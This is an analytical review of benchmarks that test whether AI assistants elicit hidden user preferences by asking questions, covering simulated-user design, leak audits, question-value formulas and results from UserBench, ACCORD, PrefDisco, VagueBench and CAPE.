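When a system failed to recover a trait, the researchers also had a judge decide whether the task could have revealed it. The assistant without memory recovered nothing, so the judge assessed all 1,550 traits for it and found the task unsuitable for 73 (4.7%). Self-image was the worst category, with 38 unsuitable tasks out of 250, while preferences about help had five out of 250. These figures depend on the judge, since GPT-5.5 in the same role attributed none of the failures to the task.

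Users may not reveal a trait even when the task is suited to it. For the three systems whose full memory the model could read, about 94% of traits were either recovered or, according to a judge, disclosed in the conversation. Adjusting for the judge's errors, as measured in a small human audit, lowers this to about 87%. Users may therefore never have revealed roughly one trait in eight, in which case no memory system could have stored it.

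*MemAudit* has a weaker check against guessing. The critic judges whether the first message hints at a trait, but does not measure how often a guess would earn credit. The model that describes the traits has instructions to answer "unknown" when it finds no evidence, and the judge gives that answer zero. The assistant without memory scored exactly zero, but because of this rule, its score does not show that guesses would fail.

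A model that did guess would probably score some points. One user's hidden trait was "Quietly fair, by-the-book", and the judge gave 0.75 to the description "values practical fairness and equal treatment", which would fit many people. The researchers could measure the baseline score for guessing by showing a model only the first message and requiring it to guess every trait.

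## Deciding when a simulated user reveals a preference

If the assistant can ask questions, it can also learn hidden preferences from the simulated user's replies. The designer therefore needs rules for what the user reveals and when. These rules affect the score a good deal, because the same assistant will do better with a talkative user than with a reticent one.

### The choices a designer faces

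Suppose again that a user wants Sichuan food and types only "Book me a table for dinner on Friday." The designer first has to decide whether the simulated user volunteers anything. The user might add that she wants something spicy, comment on the restaurants the assistant suggests, or only answer questions. The more she volunteers, the less the test measures whether the assistant asks.

The next choice is how specific a question must be before the simulated user reveals a preference. "What kind of food would you like?" clearly deserves an answer, but "Any preferences?" is harder to handle. If the user responds with her whole list, an assistant can pass every test with one stock question. If she refuses to answer, the assistant loses credit for a question that most people would answer. One compromise is for her to reveal a single preference in response to a broad question.

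The designer also has to decide how the simulated user should answer an irrelevant question, such as whether Friday is a special occasion. The safest reply is that she has nothing particular in mind. Without a rule, the model playing her may make something up. In the Mumbai example from Tsaknakis and colleagues, the simulated user's only listed preference was to avoid spicy food, but it told one assistant that it wanted to try butter chicken, biryani and paneer tikka. Invented preferences like these can lead the assistant to cater to tastes that the judge ignores, even though they don't leak the listed one.

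Finally, the user may reveal a preference after a delay, even if the assistant never asks about it. This stops the conversation from stalling and shows whether an assistant that asks poor questions can still use a preference once it has one. The drawback is that the assistant receives information it did nothing to obtain.

### UserBench: counting what the assistant asked for

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets a rule for each of these choices. The assistant plans a trip, typically with two to four bookings from among flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, first gives the basic details of the trip but no preferences. GPT-4o also sorts each message the assistant sends to the user into one of four types, and the type determines the reply.

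| The assistant's message | The user's reply |
|---|---|
| A specific question about a preference the user has ("What exact model of the car do you like?") | Hints at that preference |
| A specific question about something else | Has no preference on this, or may have mentioned it already |
| A broad question ("Do you have any preferences for the car?") | Calls the question too vague and asks for a more specific one |
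| Anything else | Continues the conversation without revealing a preference |

If three assistant messages in a row fail to address a preference, the user brings up one of its remaining preferences at random. It always does so indirectly. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule.

The rule on broad questions is strict, because a human travel agent could reasonably ask whether a customer has any preferences for the car, and most customers would answer. An assistant therefore sometimes fails this test because it doesn't ask in the way the simulator requires.

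Qian and colleagues (2025) separately count the preferences the assistant obtained by asking and those the user released after a delay. The table gives their results for four of the eleven models, each allowed to choose one option per booking.

| Model | All preferences revealed | Revealed after a question | Released after a delay | Bookings that met the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 26.3% | 7.9% | 31.8% |
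| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 24.1% | 3.3% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% | 11.2% | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned slightly more preferences in total than GPT-4o. But it obtained less than half as many by asking, and it learned most of its preferences through the delay rule. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained the same share by asking, but one model's total was twice the other's.

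The delay rule can reward bad conversation. The easiest scenarios have only four preferences, so an assistant could learn them all by making small talk for twelve messages and still have eight of its twenty turns left for searching and booking.

No model obtained more than 26.3% of the preferences by asking. These models are all old now, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants, but the difference between the two counts would matter for any model.

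The booking scores are also hard to interpret without a guessing baseline. Each search normally returns three suitable options, ten unsuitable ones and five that are obviously wrong, such as a flight lasting 1,000 hours. An assistant that discarded the obviously wrong options and picked at random from the rest would choose a suitable one 23% of the time (3 in 13). Eight of the eleven models scored lower. Some of them probably missed bookings because their searches failed, so they may not have been guessing, but their scores are no evidence that they served the user's preferences.

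When the models could offer several options per booking, GPT-4o's success rate doubled to 72.5%, while the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27.3% to 15.1%. Qian and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to guessing and covering more of the options. It would help to report success separately for preferences the assistant asked about, those the user revealed after a delay, and those that never came up.

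### AcCoRD: preferences that a question may not reach

In UserBench, users have their preferences from the start and will reveal them to anyone who asks properly. *ACCORD* (2026), published in August, adds preferences that the user can compromise on, that cannot be met, or that the user has not yet thought of. The table applies ACCORD's rules to the dinner example. Its scores are ranges across five models using a standard prompt, counting only tasks they completed, and 1 means full satisfaction.

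| Kind of preference | What the user reveals, and when | Dinner example | Shopping score | Travel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unstated | The preference, when the assistant asks about it | Sichuan food | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | Its flexibility, once the assistant reports difficulty | A quiet room, though a noisy one would do | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | A fallback, once the assistant says the first choice is unavailable | A table at 7:00, or 8:30 if that is full | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
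| Triggered | The preference, once the assistant mentions the specific feature | A table outdoors, which had not occurred to her | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

There are 100 shopping tasks, with a catalogue of about 1.2 million products, and 100 travel tasks adapted from UserBench. Shopping tasks have about five preferences on average, and travel tasks about eleven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but satisfied every preference in only 25.7% of shopping tasks and 21.0% of travel tasks.

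Another prompt made the assistant declare at each step whether it was unsure about a preference and, if so, ask the user. This made little difference to the GPT and Claude models, but Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that its completion rate on travel tasks fell from 95.7% to 22.5%.

The scores for different kinds of preference are not directly comparable, because an assistant that misses a flexible preference still earns partial credit, between 0.3 and 0.7 in the travel tasks. The score for fixed preferences also does not show that the assistant asked about them. DeepSeek V3.2 satisfied 71% of fixed preferences in shopping, although it sent the user no messages in at least half of the tasks it completed. Hints in the request, sensible defaults or luck must account for a good part of that 71%.

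*ACCORD* concludes that triggered preferences are the hardest kind for all models on both sets of tasks. That is clearly true on the shopping tasks, but on the travel tasks three of the five models did slightly better on triggered preferences than on unachievable ones. One likely reason is that each travel search contains only one option that satisfies everything, so an assistant that finds it by using the other preferences also gets the triggered one right without having raised it.

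The simulated user also sometimes breaks the rules for triggered preferences. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check its messages against eight tests. When the assistant mentioned the relevant feature, the user revealed the preference as it should only 78.2% of the time in shopping and 75.0% in travel. An assistant could therefore mention the right feature and still not be told the preference. These failures cannot explain shopping scores below 0.23, but they make the travel results harder to interpret.

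Premature disclosure was much rarer for triggered preferences. The simulated user correctly withheld them in 99.7% of the relevant shopping messages and 95.7% of the travel ones. It was less reliable with fallbacks. Of the messages that revealed a fallback, 16.4% in shopping and 12.5% in travel did so before the assistant had said the first choice was unavailable. These leaks make negotiation look easier than it is.

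### A user who comments on drafts

Tsaknakis and colleagues tested how much difference a more forthcoming user makes. Their benchmark has three tasks. In the first, 20 Questions, the assistant can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify an object. The second is the question-answering task that includes the Mumbai example. In the third, the assistant summarises a text for a user with two or three preferences about the summary, such as an emphasis on medical details.

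The researchers report overall success rates of 32% to 98%, depending on the task, topic and number of preferences. Individual results vary even more. Claude 3.5 Haiku identified only 7% of the fruits when it did not know the object was a fruit, while two models satisfied every user who had a single preference about medical care. With three preferences, the four models succeeded 87% to 93% of the time on medical care but only 17% to 50% on shopping.

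The scoring rule is generous because the assistant needs only one draft to pass. If each draft had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, ten drafts would give the assistant a 65% chance of success. Successive drafts by the same model resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller.

In the standard version of all three tasks, the user only answers questions. For summaries, the researchers also tried an active user, who sees the assistant's draft each turn and can either answer the question or comment on the draft. They tested two models on three kinds of text. In five of the six comparisons, success was between 64% and 80% with the standard user and between 96% and 100% with the active user. In the sixth, Claude 3.5 Haiku on Wikipedia articles, it rose from 67% to 80%.

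This shows that the models could usually write a suitable summary once the user had told them what was wrong. The size of the gain also reflects how well informed the active user was, since it could compare each draft with the same list of preferences that the judge used. Few real users could identify what was missing as precisely as the active user does in the published example. It ignores the assistant's question and asks for more about fundraising and the financial side of a dog's care, which is almost word for word its second hidden preference.

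Tsaknakis and colleagues argue that the passive user is more realistic, because people seldom stay so engaged or know their own preferences so well, but they offer no data from real users to support this. People plausibly begin with short requests and leave out much of what matters to them, but they may still respond when they see a result. "Too long" and "not that place, it's noisy" are easy to say, and people can often recognise what they dislike before they can describe what they want.

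The passive user is also unrealistically patient. It truthfully answers up to ten questions before it gets a list of restaurants, while a real user might give up by the third. So the passive user is not quite the "worst case" that the researchers call it.

A passive simulated user tests whether the assistant can find a preference by asking, and an active one tests whether the assistant can use a correction. Neither shows how often assistants succeed with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulated user with people on 165 customer-service tasks, while keeping the assistant and the scoring the same. A similar experiment on hidden preferences could record how often people volunteer them.

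### Keeping the simulated user from giving too much away

The surest way to stop a simulated user from leaking a preference is to withhold the preference from it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in 819 tasks covering food delivery, local services and travel. Its 56 imaginary users express their preferences in past conversations and records of searches, orders and reviews. The simulated user receives the current request but none of the preferences. If the assistant asks about one, the user replies with something like "whatever" or "you decide".

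Refusals can also reveal a user's preferences, as when she turns down three mild restaurants in a row. VitaBench 2.0 therefore prompts its simulated user to judge a recommendation only by the conditions stated in the request, and to give no reason if it objects.

This design suits preferences that the history reveals, because the assistant should not need to ask about them. But it can also lead the judge to enforce a preference that the user has just waived. If she says "you decide" about the food, the judge might still fail the assistant for not booking Sichuan, even though the assistant could reasonably take her latest words at face value.

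Some tasks require the assistant to ask a question. In one, the history shows that the user likes strong coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon, and she asks for coffee before a meeting without saying when it is. If the assistant asks, the simulated user has a prepared answer, "The meeting is in the afternoon." This answer reveals only the time, so the assistant still has to get the preference from the history.

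With the whole history available, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 50.3% of all tasks on average. The Claude models averaged 46.0% on ordinary personalisation tasks, but only 27.4% on tasks that required the assistant to obtain missing information. When Chen and colleagues gave the assistant the user's true preferences in an oracle condition, the Claude models still averaged only 51.2%, so a large share of the failures were not caused by a failure to discover preferences.

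A simulated user with no preferences cannot be used to test whether the assistant can elicit them. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the simulated user hidden details. The user answers direct questions about these details and declines to answer anything else. The assistant works across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. In one task, a user wants to move a family dinner, and none of the services contains her preferred time. The 199 tasks of this sort have 268 hidden details in total, usually one per task.

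The one exception is that if the assistant states a wrong value, such as the wrong time for the dinner, the user may correct it while there is still time to change the booking. This is realistic, but it lets an assistant obtain the detail by guessing aloud. A designer who wants to measure asking should count these corrections separately, just as UserBench counts delayed releases.

Human reviewers read 100 of the MultiVerse conversations and found that the simulated user had kept to its guidelines in 97. With a sample of that size, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about 8%. The hidden details also appear to have been hard to guess, since the assistant succeeded only 4.7% of the time when it finished without consulting the user.

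Yang and colleagues justify these limits by citing error rates from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents that took its retail and airline tasks from an earlier benchmark and added new ones about telecoms. Annotators found errors by the simulated user in 40% of retail and 47% of airline conversations, which used an older simulator, and in 16% of telecoms conversations, which used a more constrained one. Errors serious enough to prevent the assistant from completing the task occurred in 12% of retail, 13% of airline and 6% of telecoms conversations, although a note to the same results says there were none in telecoms.

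The annotators checked whether each of the simulated user's messages followed the simulator's general guidelines and the task instructions, used the user's own tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. A stilted reply would count as an error just as a premature disclosure would, so these figures are not leak rates. *τ²-Bench* attributes the improvement in telecoms to an environment that leaves the user fewer things to do. That explanation is sensible, but the telecoms tasks differ from the others in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. It does support checking the simulator for errors before attributing a failure to the assistant.

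### Knowledge that affects behaviour without being mentioned

Reading transcripts will catch a simulated user that reveals too much, but may miss one whose choices reflect information it never mentions. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in simulated survey respondents.

The study paired 178 obscure but real things, such as food supplements, household chemicals and companies, with invented ones that had similar-sounding names. Psyllium husk, for example, was paired with "Psyllyer humb". The study excluded any invented name that one of the tested models claimed to recognise. Each model then played people with little knowledge of the subject and rated both items on a seven-point scale. In the main condition, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item.

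If the model can set its knowledge aside, it should give the real item and its twin about the same rating. The twin controls for the character's general rating habits and, as far as possible, for how the name sounds. A consistent gap therefore suggests that the model's knowledge of the real item has affected the answer.

The simulated people never claimed to know the real items when asked directly (two models each answered 96 such questions). Yet they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than those items' twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), and all five models showed a gap.

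For items with a bad record, the average gap was close to zero because two opposite effects largely cancelled out, so checking only the average would have missed both. The simulated people rated real household chemicals and food additives 0.36 points below their twins, on questions that were fairly direct about the hazard. They rated real companies and civic organisations 0.44 points above their twins, despite their bad records.

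The effect is modest. Simulated experts, who were free to use what they knew, rated the good items at least 2.8 points above the bad ones. Lee and colleagues also could not rule out that real names sound more plausible than invented ones, and they had no human respondents for comparison.

Their experiment also concerns knowledge from a model's training, whereas a simulated user in a preference test has the secret in its prompt. Secrets in the prompt are probably no easier to ignore. The AcCoRD user's instructions, for instance, list preferences it is not supposed to have formed yet. If these make it warmer towards certain products early on, the assistant can infer the preferences even though no single message breaks a rule. Asking the simulated user whether it is keeping the secret would not be a reliable check, because the simulated people in their experiment denied knowing items that still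 affected their ratings.

### How to audit transcripts for leaks

A designer can check for both kinds of leak with a fairly short procedure.

1. For each hidden preference, write down what may release it: a specific question, a feature the assistant mentions, a wrong guess that the user corrects, or a delay.
2. Find the first message in which the user gives the preference away, including by refusing something, and record what prompted it. If nothing on the list did, it is a leak.
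3. Record the opposite faults as well, namely preferences that the user withheld after a proper question and tastes that it invented.
4. Have people read every suspected leak and a random sample of the other conversations, as the researchers behind *Why Bother Me Again?* did with individual sentences. If a sample of 300 conversations contains no leaks, the true rate is probably below 1%.
5. To look for hints that no single message makes obvious, send the same assistant messages to two versions of the user, one who likes Sichuan food and one who likes Italian, and stop before either is allowed to reveal it. Then have another model guess which version wrote each set of replies. If it is right clearly more than half the time, the preference is leaking.
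6. Score the assistants again without the affected conversations, and compare the leak rates between assistants. An assistant that talks for longer gives the user more chances to slip, so even rare leaks can change a close ranking.

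## Measuring whether the assistant asks, and whether asking helps

A designer can test whether an assistant asks about preferences once the simulated user follows sound rules for revealing them. The test also needs a standard for when the assistant should ask, because every question takes the user's time.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose again that half of all users want Sichuan food. Score a booking 1 if it matches the user's taste and 0 if it doesn't, and subtract c for the inconvenience to the user if the assistant asks a question. An assistant that books Sichuan without asking has an expected score of 0.5. If it asks first, it will book the right place, so its expected score is 1 − c. Asking is therefore better when c is below 0.5.

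If the user's history makes the assistant 90% confident that she wants Sichuan food, a guess is worth 0.9, and asking the same question is better only when c is below 0.1. A test therefore shouldn't reward every question, because that would give this assistant credit for bothering a user whose answer it almost certainly knew.

Whether the assistant should ask also depends on how bad a wrong guess would be. If a wrong booking also loses the user a deposit, so that it is worth −2 rather than 0, a guess with a 90% chance of being right is worth only 0.7 on average, and asking is better as long as the penalty for asking is below 0.3.

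These sums assume that the answer settles the matter, which many answers don't. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a general formula for the value of asking a question a after a conversation h:

V(a | h) = Eₒ[max E(U | h, a, o)] − max E(U | h)

U is how good the outcome is for the user, o is her answer, and each maximum is over the assistant's possible actions. The first term is the best expected outcome once the assistant has her answer, averaged over the answers she might give. The second is the best expected outcome if the assistant acts now.

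Suppose 50% of users want Sichuan food, 30% want Italian and 20% want Japanese, and a correct booking scores 1. Without asking, the assistant does best by booking Sichuan, for an expected score of 0.5. If it asks "Would you like Sichuan?", half of users say yes and get the right booking. For the rest, its best guess is Italian, which is right 60% of the time. The expected score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the question adds 0.3 before any penalty for asking. Asking "What kind of food would you like?" adds 0.5. A question about wine adds nothing if no answer would change the booking, even if the assistant learns a lot about the user.

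The formula covers the case where the assistant asks one question and then acts, so it undervalues a question that mainly helps the assistant ask a better one next. M R and colleagues also acknowledge this complication.

### Scoring needless questions

A benchmark can apply this by deducting points for asking. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does so in RegretBench, which tests ambiguous factual questions and product searches. An assistant scores 1 for identifying what the user meant, with deductions for every token it writes and for faults such as irrelevant or repeated questions.

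Under this rule, a model can succeed often and still score badly. On the factual questions, K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74% of the time but scored −4.24, while GPT-4.1 succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.66. K2-Think asked more questions (4.1 on average, against 1.2 for GPT-4.1), but that explains only part of the gap. Llama 4 Scout asked 2.1 questions, about half as many as K2-Think, yet its token penalty was only a twentieth as large. Most of K2-Think's penalty must therefore come from how much it wrote, perhaps including reasoning that a user would never read, so a per-token penalty is a poor measure of how much trouble a question causes.

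The ranking also depends on how the simulated user behaves. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both scored about 0.57 with a cooperative user, but with a vague user Qwen fell to 0.43 and Llama only to 0.53.

Ning and colleagues report two separate figures instead of setting a penalty for asking. They can do this because they label where each missing detail can be found. Recall is the share of details available only from the user that the assistant asked about. Precision is the share of its requests that obtained a new detail of this kind. In their example of booking the usual restaurant, an assistant that asks which restaurant, what time and how many people has a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%, because only the user can supply the time and the number of people, but the question about the restaurant is needless.

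The seven agents tested, all from 2026, had recall between 10.6% and 44.2% and precision between 60% and 77%. The low recall clearly shows that the agents asked too little. The precision figures are much less reliable because some agents hardly asked anything. Gemini 3.7 Flash's percentages imply 12 useful requests out of 17, so its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 87%. Adding a phase for clarifying questions before the task could raise recall and task success substantially, but it lowered precision.

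### PrefDisco: comparing asking with knowing

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that asks about the user with the same model given no information about her and given complete information. This comparison shows whether the answers improved the result, which counting questions does not.

They took 100 problems from each of ten existing benchmarks, covering mathematics, logic, science, medicine, general knowledge and social reasoning, and paired each problem with ten invented people. The correct answer to a problem is the same for everyone, but each person has hidden preferences about how it is explained. One person might want plain language and analogies, while another wants technical terms.

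Each preference j has a value vⱼ, such as "little jargon", and a weight wⱼ for how much this person cares about it on this problem. The weights add up to 1. A judge (GPT-4.1) gives the response r a score gⱼ, from 1 to 5, for how well it matches each value. The overall score is the weighted average:

PrefAlign = Σⱼ wⱼ × gⱼ(r, vⱼ)

Suppose a user gives plain language a weight of 0.5, analogies 0.3 and brevity 0.2. A response that scores 5, 3 and 1 on these gets 2.5 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.6.

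Every model worked under three conditions. In the baseline, it received only the problem. In the discovery condition, its instructions were to learn about the user by asking before it answered, with a limit of five turns and a simulated user who answered only what it asked, as briefly as possible. In the oracle condition, it received the full list of preferences at the start. A normalised score then places discovery between the other two:

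NormAlign = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

If a model scores 2.8 in the baseline, 3.1 after asking and 4.3 with the full list, its normalised score is 100 × 0.3 / 1.5 = 20, meaning that asking raised its score by a fifth as much as the full list did.

This measure becomes unstable when the oracle barely beats the baseline. If the oracle score were 2.9 instead of 4.3, the same improvement from 2.8 to 3.1 would give a normalised score of 300, and a drop from 2.8 to 2.7 would give −100. If the oracle score were 2.7, below the baseline, the improvement would give −300. Ta and colleagues divide by a similar gap in one of their measures but set a minimum for it. This prevents the change of sign, but a very small minimum still allows very large scores. It is safer to average the three raw scores over many cases before dividing, and to publish them alongside the ratio.

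### What PrefDisco found

Li, Bose and colleagues tested 21 models on the ten tasks. In 61 of the 210 model-task pairs (29.0%), the normalised score was negative, meaning the response after asking suited the user less well than the generic one. The highest score was only 40.3, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on AIME competition mathematics problems. Nine of the negative scores were within two points of zero and may be noise, but others were far below zero, such as −50.4 for o3 on logic problems.

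In one published example, asking questions lowered the model's score. The user was a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi with a problem about percentages. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked whether she wanted a step-by-step solution, which it had already given in the baseline, and then asked her to confirm the wording of the problem. It scored 2.82 in the baseline, 2.56 after asking and 4.06 with the full list, for a normalised score of −21.

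The example also casts doubt on the measurement. The solutions before and after asking use the same algebra in nearly the same steps. The judge gave the second more credit for its connection to the real world because the problem was about students at a party, which was equally true of the first. Some of the difference between 2.82 and 2.56 therefore comes from inconsistent judging.

This user also has 23 weighted preferences, none weighted above about 0.054, so five questions about one preference each could cover at most 27% of the total weight. An assistant can do better by asking about her life and inferring preferences from her answers (her work suggests she would like analogies with flowers), but five short answers still could not support a score near the oracle's.

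It is also uncertain whether people would care about these preferences. A language model decided which ones were relevant to each problem, and three annotators checked 400 of its decisions. The paper reports 61.5% accuracy against their majority vote. Its appendix describes this as the annotators' average agreement with that vote, but when three people make yes-or-no choices, their average agreement with their own majority is at least 66.7%. The figure is more likely the model's agreement with the annotators, for which random guessing would average 50%.

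The models asked about 1.5 questions on average (the paper gives both 1.42 and 1.48), although they had five turns. Li, Bose and colleagues treat this as a failure to ask enough. But the discovery prompt instructs the model to start with "one or two clarifying questions", so the average is close to the number requested.

Asking more questions was associated with better alignment overall (a correlation of 0.445). But when models had to ask a fixed number of questions, asking more improved alignment on social reasoning and reduced it on mathematics and science. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that these models would have done better by asking more.

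Personalising also seemed to make the answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of problems in the baseline, 61.8% in the oracle condition and 60.1% after asking. The researchers conclude that handling preferences inherently lowers accuracy, since it fell even when the model had no need to ask. But the instructions could also explain the drop, because the baseline had no system prompt, whereas the oracle prompt told the model that matching the preferences was its "primary goal". A fairer comparison would give the model the same preferences and tell it to prioritise getting the answer right.

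These 2025 results come from models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how well current assistants use a user's answers. The models were also told to ask, so the results cannot show whether a model would ask without being told to.

### VagueBench: removing details from real requests

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested this with VagueBench. They began with more than 100,000 requests to a commercial AI assistant, from users who had agreed to let their requests be used for research, and kept 4,930 that stated a clear goal and enough detail to act on. Language models then listed the goals and details in each request, and the researchers produced two vaguer versions of it.

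The first version hides only the goal. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications becomes a request to "work on" the article that keeps the bullet points and the topic. The second version also removes most of the details. In one example, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, with a private room and a budget of about $120 a head. She types only "Palo Alto Japanese food". On average, the first version keeps 77.0% of the original information and the second keeps 18.7%.

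Because the researchers removed the information themselves, they know exactly what is missing. A simulated user holds the full request and reveals a detail when the assistant asks about it. The benchmark has three measures:

- **Asking rate:** how often the model's first reply is a question rather than an answer.
- **Recovery per turn:** the number of missing goals and details it obtains, divided by the number of turns it spends asking. Only conversations in which it asked count.
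- **Coverage:** how well the final answer matches the full request. If P is the share of the answer's goals and details that belong to the request, and R is the share of the request's goals and details that the answer covers, coverage is 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the full request contains six items, and the answer covers three of them and adds one that isn't in the request. Then P is 0.75, R is 0.5 and coverage is 0.6.

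The test set has 250 requests in each version. The last two columns of this table are for the vaguest version.

| Model | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked when most details were missing too | Recovery per turn | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.35 | 0.36 |
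| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.23 | 0.35 |

Every model asked in fewer than 11% of cases. The recovery figures are based on very few conversations (nine for Gemini), so they cannot be used to rank the models reliably.

The three proprietary models seldom asked anything, yet they scored above 0.5 in the coverage column. An answer limited to what the vaguest requests still state would score roughly 0.3, so the models must have filled in many of the missing details correctly, from context or by guessing.

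These asking rates probably make the models look worse than they are. If a model recommends three restaurants and then asks about the budget, VagueBench counts the reply as an answer, although many users would find it more helpful than a bare question. The benchmark also treats asking as the right response to every vague request. By the calculation above, whether asking is right depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. For "Palo Alto Japanese food", a wrong guess does little harm, because the user can easily correct a short list of restaurants.

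Zhang and colleagues checked whether the vague requests called for a question. Two graduate students judged that at least 96% of the requests without a goal called for one, and that all of the vaguest ones did. But the students saw each vague request next to the full one, so they knew what was missing. Someone who saw only the vague requests might have judged that fewer of them called for a question.

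### Training a model to ask

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions, using a method they call DialogGRPO. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but with all the conversations prepared in advance.

1. For each training request, a stronger model that can see the missing details proposes several questions. The simulated user answers them, and the process repeats from each new state of knowledge.
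2. States in which the assistant has learned the same things count as one, whatever order it learned them in. This turns a large tree of conversations into a smaller network.
3. Each question earns an immediate reward for the details it recovers, up to a cap. It also earns the average result of the conversations that could follow, which is their final coverage minus a charge λ for every question.
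4. The method compares each question's reward with those of the other questions proposed at the same point. Training makes the model more likely to ask the ones that did better.

The penalty λ plays the same role as c in the dinner example, so whoever trains the model decides how readily it asks by setting λ. The trained model never sees the missing details.

A model could get a high asking rate by asking every time, so the researchers also gave it the 250 complete requests, where it doesn't need to ask anything. The table compares the trained model with the original and with a version that is only told in its prompt that it may ask when necessary.

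| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked when most details were missing too | Asked when nothing was missing | Coverage when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.58 |
| With a prompt to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.59 |
| Trained | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.74 |

The prompted model asked more often about complete requests than about those with no goal. The prompt made it ask more often, but not more selectively. The trained model had learned to tell vague requests from complete ones. It asked about at least 88% of the vague requests and only 5.2% of the complete ones.

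After training, the model's coverage also rose, from 0.49 to 0.64 when the goal was missing and from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to the information the model recovered by asking. But coverage also rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where there was nothing to recover, so training must have changed how the model writes its answers. That change could account for the whole gain of 0.15 on requests without a goal. The gain of 0.29 on the vaguest requests is too large for that change alone to explain, so asking probably did help there.

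The training and test requests came from the same assistant, and the skill transferred less well to other material. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1% but still far below 88%.

The simulated user was also more cooperative than many people are. There is some evidence that similar training can help real users. M R and colleagues removed details from image descriptions and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, participants then used an assistant to reproduce a reference image. They got closer to the image with the trained model, in less time and with fewer questions. Because they had a definite target, the model's questions were probably easier to answer than questions about tastes they had never put into words.

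### Asking a few questions and inferring the rest

If a user has 15 possible preferences but will answer only five questions, the assistant has to infer the others. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CAPE, which uses the way preferences tend to go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.

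CAPE first learns these links from the complete profiles of other users. With a new user, it works as follows:

1. It starts with a belief about the user that reflects the whole population.
2. It picks a preference to ask about, such as the one it is most unsure of or the one whose answer should tell it most about the others.
3. The user gives a rating from 1 to 5 or says she has no strong preference.
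4. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, so that types of user who would be likely to give that answer become more probable.
5. After five questions, it predicts all of her preferences, including those it never asked about.
6. A separate model (GPT-4.1) receives the problem and the predicted profile and writes the response.

Suppose, for example, that there are two equally common types of diner. Among adventurous diners, 80% like spicy food and 90% like noisy places. Among the rest, the figures are 20% and 30%. Before asking anything, the assistant should estimate a 60% chance that a user likes noisy places. If she says she likes spicy food, the chance that she is adventurous rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that she likes noisy places rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. Bose and colleagues tried a version with types like these, but their main results use a linear regression that predicts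 each preference from the answers so far.

Every method in the comparison uses the same separate answering model, which is a useful control. The model is not given the invented person's biography, and it is prompted to use only the preferences in the profile and "neutral defaults" for everything else. This makes it less likely to add its own guesses, so differences in score should come from the profiles.

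Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four of the PrefDisco tasks, after removing the most common preferences to make the test harder. Each user cared about only two to four preferences. The scores use the same kind of normalisation as PrefDisco, with 0 for a generic response and 100 for one written with the user's true profile.

| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
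|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average profile of other users | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

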